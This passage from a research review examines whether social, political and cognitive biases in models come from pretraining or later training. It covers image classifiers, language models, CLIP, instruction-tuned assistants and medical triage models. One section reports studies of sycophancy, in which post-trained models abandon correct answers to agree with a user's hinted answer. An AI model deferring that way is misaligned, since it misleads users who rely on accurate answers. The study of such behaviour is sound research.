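Steed and colleagues point out that the share of women is only a proxy for whatever in the data causes the bias. Removing some biographies does not change how the remaining ones describe men and women. This is plausible, but it means that the share of women predicts the bias well in the regression without causing it. An adapter who relied on the regression would have balanced the data without reducing the bias.

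When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned identity terms from the adaptation data, the model without pretraining lost its pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09 with the original), but the pretrained model kept it (0.93). The pretrained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, which Steed and colleagues suspect it had learned from pejorative uses on the web. The bias that remained is inherited by the causal definition, since the same adaptation from a different starting point did not produce it. The result also fits the linear argument for persistence, in which training cannot correct a feature that never appears in the adaptation data.

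But a few mentions of a group were enough to give the model without pretraining the same biases as RoBERTa. So in this task, pretraining determined how the model treated a group when the adaptation data didn't mention that group, and otherwise made little difference to which groups the model misjudged.

A more recent paper on language models, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), also finds that generic cleaning is not enough. It concludes that fine-tuning on debiased data reduces a model's bias only if the changes to the data target biases the model already has. The effect also varied with the size of the dataset, the kind of change and how finely the researchers measured bias. To apply this finding, an adapter has to test the pretrained model first.

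### Removing bias before adaptation

Steed and colleagues call upstream mitigation "mostly futile" in the cases they studied. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, also using RoBERTa. They trained the model on one task while penalising bias, discarded its last layer, and fine-tuned the rest on another dataset with no further measures against bias. One of their penalties applied whenever deleting a group term such as "Muslim" would change the model's prediction.

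The table shows results for two collections of hate speech, one from the social network Gab and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The score adds up how far each group term's false positive rate is from the overall rate on a set of artificial sentences, so lower is better.

| Training | Adapted to Gab | Adapted to Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa | 20.0 | 11.5 |
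| First trained on the other collection, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| First trained on the other collection, with penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Penalty during the final fine-tuning | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement from the earlier stage came from the extra hate-speech training rather than from the penalty. The remaining differences of 1.8 and 1.4 points are within the variation between runs. The penalty's effect was clearer when the two stages used separate halves of the Gab collection, where it lowered the score from 17.7 to 10.0. In a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns, the treated model did worse than one fine-tuned directly from RoBERTa. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter achieved far more in every column of the table by acting during the final fine-tuning. They recommend the upstream method because it spares the adapter from collecting data on sensitive attributes.

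Freezing the treated layers helped on Gab (7.8 instead of 12.2) but hurt on Stormfront (8.2 instead of 6.9), even though it should preserve the benefit. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen network has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple, spurious clues.

Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, argue that the benefit of debiasing fades because models relearn the bias from the adaptation data. They debiased BERT, an older language model, by training it further on text with the gendered words swapped. Then they fine-tuned it on between 100 and 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. Its StereoSet score stayed close to that of the debiased model with the smallest sets, but drifted up with more data, to a maximum of about 55.

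They conclude that the debiased model's score is approximately a lower bound for the adapted model's score. This partly supports both views, since the starting model sets the lowest score an adapter can expect and the adaptation data determine how far above it the adapted model ends up. The bound is an observed pattern and depends on the adaptation data being biased, as Liu, Afshari and colleagues say most are. Data that countered the stereotype could presumably bring a model's score below the bound. The score also measures the model's preference for stereotyped sentences after fine-tuning, not its errors on the task.

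### How much adaptation data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky's 2023 experiments on faces show more precisely when the starting point matters. They fine-tuned every layer of their gender classifier and of the three control models on 1,024 CelebA photographs, for each of 11 attributes. Starting from the gender classifier produced more bias than starting from the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), but not for the other seven.

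Three conditions made inheritance more likely. One was a strong correlation between the attribute and gender in the adaptation data:

correlation level = women with the attribute ÷ (women with the attribute + men with the attribute)

At a level of 50 per cent, gender does not help a model predict. The further the level is from 50 per cent, the more accurate a model can be by continuing to use gender.

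Another condition was low salience, meaning that the attribute is harder to see than gender. To measure this, Wang and Russakovsky trained a model on pictures in which the attribute and gender always coincided, so it could succeed by learning either one. They then tested the model on pictures in which the two did not coincide, to see which it had learned better. Eyeglasses are easy to see, so a model gains little from using gender as a shortcut, whereas a slightly open mouth is much less obvious. Both effects were statistically significant, although the analysis had only 22 observations.

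The last condition was that the adaptation data contained few examples. For earrings, the gender classifier and the control reached the same level of bias after about 512 photographs. For eye bags, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took about 4,096. With the full set of 130,000, even a model trained from scratch matched them in both accuracy and bias.

More data did not always help. In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky increased the adaptation set from 1,000 to 10,000 COCO photographs, chosen so that the objects strongly predicted gender, and the gap between the gender-trained model and the control widened. They suggest that the model benefited from keeping the old correlation because the data were so skewed. So to reduce inherited bias, the extra examples must include some that the biased shortcut gets wrong.

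### Correcting a bias with a small change in the data

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to remove the bias by changing the adaptation data. For eye bags, they used MoCo, a widely available pretrained image model, and set the correlation level at 20 per cent, so that four in five people with eye bags were men. The adapted model's false positive rate was 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Its AUC, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88.

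| Correlation level in the adaptation data | AUC | FPR difference (women − men) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent, as in the test data | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30 per cent | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40 per cent | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Raising the level to 30 per cent cut the bias by about two fifths without reducing accuracy. This required new photographs, but giving more weight to some of the existing ones also helped, moving the difference from −0.45 to −0.34. With only 128 photographs, reducing the bias required larger changes.

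These results show that someone adapting a model can counteract a bias without knowing where it came from, but they are weaker evidence of its origin. The original adaptation data were heavily skewed, so part of the 46-point difference probably came from them, and reducing the skew would have helped even if MoCo had been unbiased.

The results for underrepresentation are similar. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two models to recognise 15 kinds of household object in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. One model had been pretrained on ImageNet and the other on GeoDE, a dataset designed to be diverse. With 128 adaptation photographs, 10 per cent of them from Dollar Street, the ImageNet model was right 8.4 per cent of the time and the GeoDE model 13.1 per cent. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20 per cent, which means replacing about 13 photographs, raised the ImageNet model's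 accuracy to 21.7 per cent. That is still poor, but in this test replacing those few photographs improved accuracy more than starting from the better pretrained model did.

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) also support the emphasis on the adaptation data in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They found that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps a model cope with unfamiliar kinds of input but does not protect it from biases in the adaptation data. Fine-tuning on a very small debiased set could give a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied but biased one. Mądry also worked on the experiments by Salman and colleagues that support the opposite view, so the two views do not come from entirely separate groups of researchers.

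### Frozen layers and unknown biases

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. This fits the yellow-square result but not the face experiment, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced photographs, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed for eye bags. The bias may have survived because Salman and colleagues used the same task in both stages. The biased model already performed that task fairly well, so fine-tuning had little to correct, whereas a gender classifier has to learn to detect eye bags from the beginning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

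Freezing a model's earlier layers does not by itself determine whether inherited bias remains, either. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who overcame spurious correlations by retraining only the last layer, with the whole CelebA training set available to them.

A stronger answer to Wang and Russakovsky is that the typical adapter, as Salman and colleagues describe it, has little data and downloads a model whose training data may be proprietary and whose biases nobody has documented. Wang and Russakovsky could correct a gender bias because they had chosen gender in advance and had a gender label for each photograph. An adapter who doesn't know the model's biases may balance the data by gender and leave a bias about age or skin colour untouched. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that a real task may involve several biases, and that correcting one may conflict with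 correcting another.

### More recent models

Studies since 2025 have not settled the matter. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared image models trained from scratch with models that started from ImageNet weights, across seven datasets and many training settings. Pretraining improved performance without making the models less fair, as the adaptation-data view predicts. However, a result for overall fairness does not rule out particular inherited biases.

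Speech models gave the opposite result. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) measured how well each layer of several models served different groups of speakers. Fine-tuning the models to transcribe speech barely changed the differences between groups, even with a training method designed to reduce them. The paper concludes that fine-tuning is not enough to address biases from pretraining.

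Ramos and colleagues studied CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text and often serves as the visual part of a larger system. From 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar general performance but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained the combined model to answer questions about images and write captions. They then correlated bias before and after this training for each of 28 combinations of bias measure, task and social attribute. The strongest correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically significant.

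With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate relationships. Ramos and colleagues attribute the weak results to the training setup. They froze both CLIP and Phi-3 and trained only a small connecting network, which translated CLIP's features into a form that Phi-3 could use. Because every connector had the same target, the ten systems became more alike. The average similarity between their representations of the same images rose from 0.940 to 0.994, and the spread fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value.

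Ramos and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model's bias becomes "largely irrelevant". That holds for the choice among these CLIP models, but Phi-3 is also a pretrained model, and all ten systems could have inherited the same biases from it. Detecting those biases would require replacing Phi-3 and repeating the training.

### Why the choice of measure matters

The CLIP study also shows that a ranking of models by bias can change with the choice of test images. Ramos and colleagues sorted the test images into groups, such as sports scenes and pictures with guitars, and measured each model's gender bias within each group. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. The correlation between the overall ranking and the ranking on sports scenes was −0.01. A researcher who measured upstream bias on one mixture of images and downstream bias on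 another could therefore find no transfer even if it had occurred.

Language models have the same problem. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with downstream bias when calculated on one dataset but had almost no correlation with it when calculated on another (r² = 0.025). In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, CrowS-Pairs was among the weaker predictors of downstream bias, while a word-association test predicted it well.

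*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-examined the word embeddings in which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found little correlation. It took the words for the intrinsic test from the downstream test, so that both measured the same bias. Correlations were then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but there was still little or none for detecting hate speech. Mismatched measures therefore explain part of the original result. Even so, embeddings with an intrinsic score of zero still produced a clear gender gap in the pronoun task.

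The method of adaptation also matters. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that prompting studies report stronger links between a model's biases before and after adaptation than fine-tuning studies do. Sivakumar and colleagues warn that it would be dangerous to infer from the fine-tuning studies that biases don't transfer at all.

A weak correlation does not show that adaptation has overwritten a bias, either, because associations and decisions can diverge in a model that nobody has adapted further. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current models with Chilean surnames. When forced to guess, seven rated upper-class surnames as significantly more likely than common ones to indicate high status, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points out of 100. The models then scored applicants for jobs,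 university places, fellowships and legal aid who differed only in surname. The surname had practically no effect in five models, including Gemini, and none of the other three consistently preferred the upper-class names. Across models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, though eight models are too few to estimate it well.

Experiments that change one stage and hold the other fixed are better evidence than correlations. Steed and colleagues, Wang and Russakovsky, and Salman and colleagues all ran such experiments, and their results conflict less than their conclusions. The table lists what each view predicts.

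| Condition | If the pretrained model decides | If the adaptation data decide |
|---|---|---|
| The adaptation data never show the feature behind the bias | The bias persists | It may persist, since nothing in the data counts against it |
| The data contradict the bias, but there are few examples | It persists | It weakens, and targeted examples can speed this up |
| The data contradict the bias, and there are many examples | It can persist if the model already classifies most examples correctly | It disappears |
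| The data contain the same bias | It persists | It is present whichever pretrained model the adapter uses |
| Only the last layer changes | It persists, even with debiased data | It may persist, because the old features stay in place |

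## Does a bias come from pretraining or from later training?

Most companies that adapt a language model start from an assistant that its supplier has already post-trained. Any biases in the assistant may come from pretraining, post-training or both. If pretraining determines the final bias, post-training should leave the pretrained model's biases largely in place, but if later data determine it, post-training should be able to remove those biases and add new ones. The source of a bias affects what a supplier can do about a complaint, because repeating post-training costs far less than repeating pretraining.

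### Swapping the instruction data

A direct test is to give different pretrained models the same post-training and see whether they end up with the same biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. Few of these biases are against a social group, but the same method would work for those that are.

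The researchers measured 32 biases with pairs of prompts. In the test for anchoring, one prompt asks the model how much it would allocate to some purpose, and the other asks the same question after first asking whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

In an experiment they call cross-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues trained each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both its usual instruction dataset and the other's. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They used three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which produced twelve models. The seeds change the order of the examples and the starting values of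 the newly trained weights. The researchers could then compare an OLMo model with a T5 model trained on the same dataset, as the causal definition of inherited bias requires.

They then treated each model's 32 scores as a single point, or "bias vector", and checked which models lay close together. One of their measures was the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains almost nothing. The calculation was done twice, once using one score per bias and once using separate scores for each test scenario.

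| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | Scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an algorithm that sees only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The pretrained model explains the pattern better than the dataset does, and a clustering algorithm groups the models in nearly the same way as sorting them by pretrained model. But 0.104 is low, since models that shared a pretrained model were on average only about 11 per cent closer together than models that did not. For models that shared a dataset, the figure was 4 per cent. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Their figures do rank it above the instruction data, but leave a lot of the variation unexplained by either.

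On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03. After their usual instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models positive ones. So the bias appeared only after instruction tuning, but its direction depended on the pretrained model. The researchers call this a "latent" bias that later training brings out.

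OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment shows that the choice of pretrained model matters, but not that its training data are the reason. The experiment also used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and so might make biases more likely to persist. To check this, Itzhak and colleagues analysed versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or a third dataset, ShareGPT. The models' biases again grouped by pretrained model.

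A harder problem is that the result depends on how different the datasets being compared are. Tulu-2 and Flan are both general-purpose. A dataset full of worked examples of careful reasoning, or of deliberate mistakes, might have had a much larger effect.

### When a model acquires its stereotypes

Researchers can also follow a single model through its whole training. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, or copies of a model saved partway through training. These came mainly from OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion weights and from an older family, Pythia. The table shows how often the smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion weights, preferred the stereotyped sentence across the 1,677 pairs in a revised version of CrowS-Pairs.

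| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 46.1 |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9 |
| Step 40,000 | 2.1% | 58.4 |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1 |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7 |
| End of mid-training | | 59.7 |
| After training on demonstrations | | 59.1 |
| Finished assistant | | 59.7 |

Yahia and colleagues say that the model acquired the bias within the first 130,000 steps, with most of the rise coming even earlier. Mid-training and post-training then left the overall score unchanged, though scores for particular biases changed a little more. Between the end of mid-training and the finished assistant, the score for nationality rose from 53.2 to 57.9 and the score for sexual orientation fell from 48.4 to 40.9, but the fall involves only seven sentence pairs.

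Before training, the network had learned nothing about religion, yet it assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in only 21 per cent of the pairs about religion. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, so this result presumably reflects how the words split into tokens. A score of 50 is therefore an imperfect baseline for no bias, and some of the early rise in the score may come from such tokenization effects fading during training.

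Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are partly patterns of which words occur together, and a model has to learn such patterns to predict text at all. To test this, they measured word association in samples of the pretraining data with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

Here u is the word for the group, v is the word for the trait, and P(u, v) is how often v appears within 40 words of u. Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as chance would predict, which gives a PMI of 1, and "diligent" appears half as often as chance would predict, which gives −1. The difference of 2 is the corpus's bias towards the stereotype. The researchers compared this difference with the model's preference for "lazy" or "diligent" in the same sentence, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

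Before training there was no correlation. From step 2,000 on, it was positive and statistically significant in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and post-training largely preserved it. This is good evidence that the stereotypes follow the pretraining text. A correlation of about 0.9 between the stereotype score and language ability during training is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will be correlated.

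Some experiments varied pretraining itself. Ten versions of a small Pythia model differed only in the random seed. Their overall scores on CrowS-Pairs were within 3.9 points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8 to 65.3. Twenty-five larger models differed only in their pretraining data, and their scores for physical appearance varied by 15.3 points, less than the 19.5-point range across seeds. That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so 14 pairs account for the whole difference between the highest and lowest seed. Even so, pretraining can produce a bias that an inspector could not trace to anything in the pretraining data.

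Changing the data had effects that would be hard to predict. Removing Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but the race scores on the two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. A mixture of two corpora gave a StereoSet score of 63.5, higher than either corpus alone (61.0 and 61.9).

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their results show only that ordinary post-training, which isn't designed to remove these stereotypes, doesn't remove them. Liu, Liu and colleagues, however, brought Mistral's StereoSet score close to 50 with a LoRA adapter trained after pretraining.

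### Patching activations between versions

A stable score could hide a change in how the model produces it. Yahia and colleagues checked for this with activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another to see what that part does. They measured the model's preference as the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, which they call the LPD. For each pair, such as a sentence describing Italy as full of lazy people and the same sentence with "diligent", they did the following:

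1. They ran the model normally and recorded the activations for every token at every layer. This is the clean run.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the embedding of "Italy", so that the model could no longer read the word properly. This is the corrupted run, and it weakens the preference.
3. They repeated the corrupted run, but replaced the activation for one token at one layer with its value from the clean run. If the preference returned, that activation carried the information behind it.

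The normalised indirect effect gives the share of the lost preference that returns:

NIE = (LPD restored − LPD corrupted) ÷ (LPD clean − LPD corrupted)

For gender stereotypes in pretrained OLMo 2, the clean preference was 0.241, and the noise reduced it to about 0.145. Restoring the activation for the group word at the first layer raised it to about 0.212. This recovered 0.067 of the 0.096 lost, so the NIE was 0.70.

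Finally, Yahia and colleagues patched between versions, inserting the clean activation from the pretrained model into the corrupted run of the post-trained one, then doing the reverse. If post-training had changed how the network represents the group word, the other version's activation should have worked less well than the network's own. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, it worked almost equally well. At the first layer, using the other version's activation changed the NIE by at most 0.024, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The strength of the preferences changed somewhat more, ranging from a fall of 8.9 per cent in Llama to a rise of 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2, both for stereotypes about professions.

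This fits the view that post-training leaves stereotypes unchanged, but the test was easy to pass because the two versions had almost the same weights. Their median cosine similarity was 0.987 in Llama and above 0.99 in the other models, where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction. First-layer activations would probably transfer between such similar networks whatever they represented. Patching a behaviour that post-training is known to change would show whether the method can detect a difference.

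The noise removed only about 40 per cent of the gender preference in pretrained OLMo 2, and the NIE measures only that part. The rest may depend on the group word in a way the noise didn't disrupt, or it may not depend on the group word at all, for example because one trait word is more common than the other.

### Opinions about countries and politics

The evidence that bias comes from later training is mostly from studies that ask a model questions. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of seven open-weight models. They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They repeated each scenario with different pairs of countries, in both orders, and also asked which country had acted less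 justifiably. A model with a real preference should name the other country in answer to that second question, so the main analysis used only the 31 scenarios where the answer usually switched.

The score is the log-odds of choosing China over the other country. Zero is neutral, and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. These are the results in English for the four Chinese-made models:

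| Model | Maker | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western-made models moved against China by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region, though a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent set the pretrained GLM aside because it behaved so differently from the rest. Its pretraining may have already included instructions, which would explain the difference.

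Qwen's preference extended to invented countries. It favoured one with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland. Qwen presumably learned in pretraining what Chinese names sound like, so this preference may combine that knowledge with an attitude learned in later training.

However, the size of the preference depends heavily on the test. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country.

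Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found a similar pattern in domestic politics. They gave 11 models 89 political statements, each in three wordings and with ten different introductions, and classified the replies as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. One wording reversed the statement's political meaning. In the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, the pretrained versions scored near zero overall and the instruction-tuned versions were further to the left. Their measure is

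political bias = ½ × [(agree − disagree, right-wing statements) − (agree − disagree, left-wing statements)]

where "agree" and "disagree" are shares of the replies, and a negative result means left-leaning. A model that agreed with everything would score ½ × (1 − 1) = 0, the same as a model with carefully balanced views. The pretrained models' scores also depended on the introduction. One version of Llama 2 looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt asked it to "please respond". An average near zero here does not mean that the model gives neutral answers.

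In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) argue that models acquire political leanings before post-training. They classified the political content of the datasets behind several open models and found that all the datasets leaned left. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' behaviour, and in most cases the correlation was already present before post-training. But because the pretraining and post-training data lean the same way, these correlations cannot show how much each contributed to the models' leanings.

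### Giving in to cues

The strongest evidence for later training concerns deference. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied how easily an irrelevant cue changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The cue might be a remark such as "I think the answer is C", a misleading fact, wrongly answered examples or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They counted a "flip" only when the model answered correctly without the cue and gave the wrong answer the cue suggested when it was present.

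Gupta and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of five models. In four of them, the pretrained version flipped at most 4 per cent as many times as the post-trained one. Pretrained Llama 3.1, for example, flipped 11 times, and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the pretrained version flipped more often. This may be because Qwen's developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, but the researchers could not test this explanation. If it is right, a bias from one model's post-training can enter the next model through its pretraining data.

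A pretrained model might still have the tendency internally without acting on it. To check, Gupta and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates flips from cases where the model resisted:

d = (average activation when it flips − average activation when it resists) ÷ the length of that difference

Subtracting this direction from a post-trained model's activations corrected 7 to 20 per cent of the flips, while subtracting a random direction corrected under 5 per cent. The first direction therefore has some causal effect on the answer.

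Pretrained models rarely flip, so there are too few examples to find a direction from their own flips. Gupta and colleagues gave them the prompts on which the post-trained version had flipped or resisted, and tested whether the pretrained models' activations separated the two groups. The questions that cause flips may just be harder, so the researchers repeated the test without the cues. They scored each test by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue raised the pretrained models' AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the post-trained models, the direction's AUC was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. They conclude that post-training amplifies the direction three- to fivefold.

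In that comparison, the pretrained figure subtracts the result without the cue, while the post-trained figure subtracts only chance. When both are measured against chance, the increase from pretrained to post-trained models varies with the cue. When the user suggested an answer, the AUC was already 0.70 in the pretrained models and rose to 0.83. For the other cues, the average AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.73. Pretrained models therefore seem to register an explicit suggestion, even though they seldom act on it.

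Gupta and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training. The flip rate rose from 5.3 per cent in the pretrained model to 57.7 per cent after the first stage, training on demonstrations. After that stage, the direction separated flips from resistance almost as well as it did in the finished model. These results place the change in the first stage of post-training, but they come from only one model family. Yahia and colleagues tested a smaller version of OLMo 2 and found that training on demonstrations barely changed its overall stereotype score.

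Deference could produce a bias against a group if a recruiter mentions a doubt about an applicant's background and the assistant agrees, even though deference is not itself such a bias.

### Associations from pretraining, opinions from post-training

These results suggest that word associations come from pretraining, while stated opinions and deference come from post-training. A plausible reason is that predicting text requires a model to learn which words go together, but not to hold a consistent opinion, because the text includes authors on every side. Post-training rewards the model for answering as one assistant, which has to respond somehow when a user asks for a judgement or offers one.

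The split fits the evidence on stereotypes and deference well. It fits the cross-tuning results less well, since cognitive biases appear in answers and judgements, yet the pretrained model predicted them better than the instruction data did. It also conflicts with Ceron and colleagues' finding that political stances are usually present before post-training. Steed and colleagues' regression found that the adaptation data mattered more, but it concerned errors in classifying biographies rather than associations or opinions, so it doesn't settle the question.

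The studies also measured the two kinds of bias differently. Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes through the probability of whole sentences, which works on any language model. Bladon and Bent, and Faulborn and colleagues, measured opinions through answers to questions, a format that post-training teaches. The apparent split between stereotypes and opinions could therefore come from the difference in tests.

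### Can a raw pretrained model answer the question?

The rival explanation is that pretrained models already hold these opinions but answer survey questions too poorly to show them. Yahia and colleagues found direct evidence that this can happen. When they gave OLMo 2 checkpoints the multiple-choice questions in BBQ, the early ones often failed to produce a valid answer, even after five worked examples. The two smaller models strongly favoured particular answer letters. Because BBQ spreads its stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, a model that chooses by letter gets a bias score near zero. When the test used probabilities instead, the same models preferred stereotyped sentences.

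Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot tell from their study whether post-training installs a bias or makes an existing one measurable. They checked whether the pretrained models answered in the right format, and six of the seven put at least 99 per cent of their probability on the two permitted letters. Mistral put only 0.04 per cent there. But a model can choose a valid letter without using the scenario, and its score would then average to zero once the countries were swapped.

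*From Fallback to Frontline* suggests another way post-training could reveal a bias. In this 2026 paper, Amin, Tian and colleagues asked models what share of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. In matched versions of the Ministral 3 models, post-training increased average error but made the answers vary much less. A tendency is easier to detect when answers are more consistent, but the larger average error suggests that post-training did more than reduce noise.

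The belief-bias scores are the best reason to take the rival explanation seriously. Cross-tuning showed that the direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model, even though pretrained OLMo and T5 both scored near zero. Comparing only the scores before and after instruction tuning would have suggested that the tuning created the bias. Qwen could likewise have acquired its preference for China from Chinese-language pretraining, with post-training making it visible. However, Baichuan and Yi were presumably also trained on a lot of Chinese text, and neither showed a clear preference for China.

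The rival explanation is much weaker for deference. Gupta and colleagues counted only questions the model could answer correctly without the cue, so a low flip rate does not simply reflect an inability to answer. They also found little trace of most cues in the pretrained models' activations. An auditor who compares a model with its pretrained version can therefore put more weight on a change in deference than on a change in survey answers.

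### An experiment that would decide

Bladon and Bent propose repeating their test at each stage of post-training, as Gupta and colleagues did for cues. This would show when an opinion becomes measurable, but it would not separate a new opinion from a hidden one. Amin and colleagues propose holding the pretrained model fixed while varying the post-training recipe, which would measure the effect of post-training but not that of pretraining. A decisive experiment would vary both. The bias of a model made from pretrained model i and post-training recipe j would then be

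b(i, j) = average + Pᵢ + Dⱼ + Iᵢⱼ + random variation between seeds

P is the effect of the pretrained model, D is the effect of the recipe, and I is the extra effect of their particular combination. One of the recipes should be no post-training. A hidden bias would then appear in I, because the pretrained models would score alike before post-training and differently after the same recipe. An opinion that came only from post-training would appear in D, and models pretrained on very different data would end up sharing it.

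The pretrained models should share an architecture and differ only in their data, unlike OLMo and T5. For opinions about China, one corpus might include a large amount of Chinese news and another almost none. The recipes should differ in the opinions they train into the model. One should leave out international politics, and another should favour a different country. Each combination of model and recipe would need several seeds. Researchers should also measure every bias through both sentence probabilities and answers to questions, so that they don't mistake a difference between tests for a difference between biases.

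Researchers first need to check whether the survey can detect opinions in pretrained models. They could train a pretrained model further on articles that consistently take one country's side, then give it the survey before any post-training. If the score stayed near zero, the survey could not detect such opinions, and we could learn little from the near-neutral results so far about where opinions come from.

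An experiment could reuse the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues compared, which differ only in their pretraining data. Applying four later-training recipes to each model, with three seeds per recipe, would take 300 fairly small training runs. However, these models have only about a billion weights and may be too small to answer questions about a border dispute consistently.

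## What specialised training does to bias in medical models

Researchers have audited adapted models most closely in medicine, so it is a good place to test both views on training that hospitals and companies actually do. If the pretrained model determines the final bias, a medical model's answers should vary with a patient's race, language or income much as the pretrained model's did. If the adaptation data determine it, clinical training should change that pattern, for better or worse.

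### A triage model before and after fine-tuning

The October 2026 triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues includes a direct comparison. Ten open models rated 352 children's emergency visits on the five-level urgency scale, with and without one added phrase giving a detail such as the child's race or type of insurance. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to ignore such details. They counted undertriage, where the phrase led a model to rate the visit as less urgent, separately from overtriage, where it led to a more urgent rating. Undertriage can delay care, and overtriage takes staff away from other patients.

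Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 16.02 per cent of tests before fine-tuning and 5.27 per cent after. A simple average of the published results for the 39 phrases gives 19.7 and 6.0 per cent, so the overall figures must cover a somewhat different set of tests. Either way, the rate fell by about two thirds.

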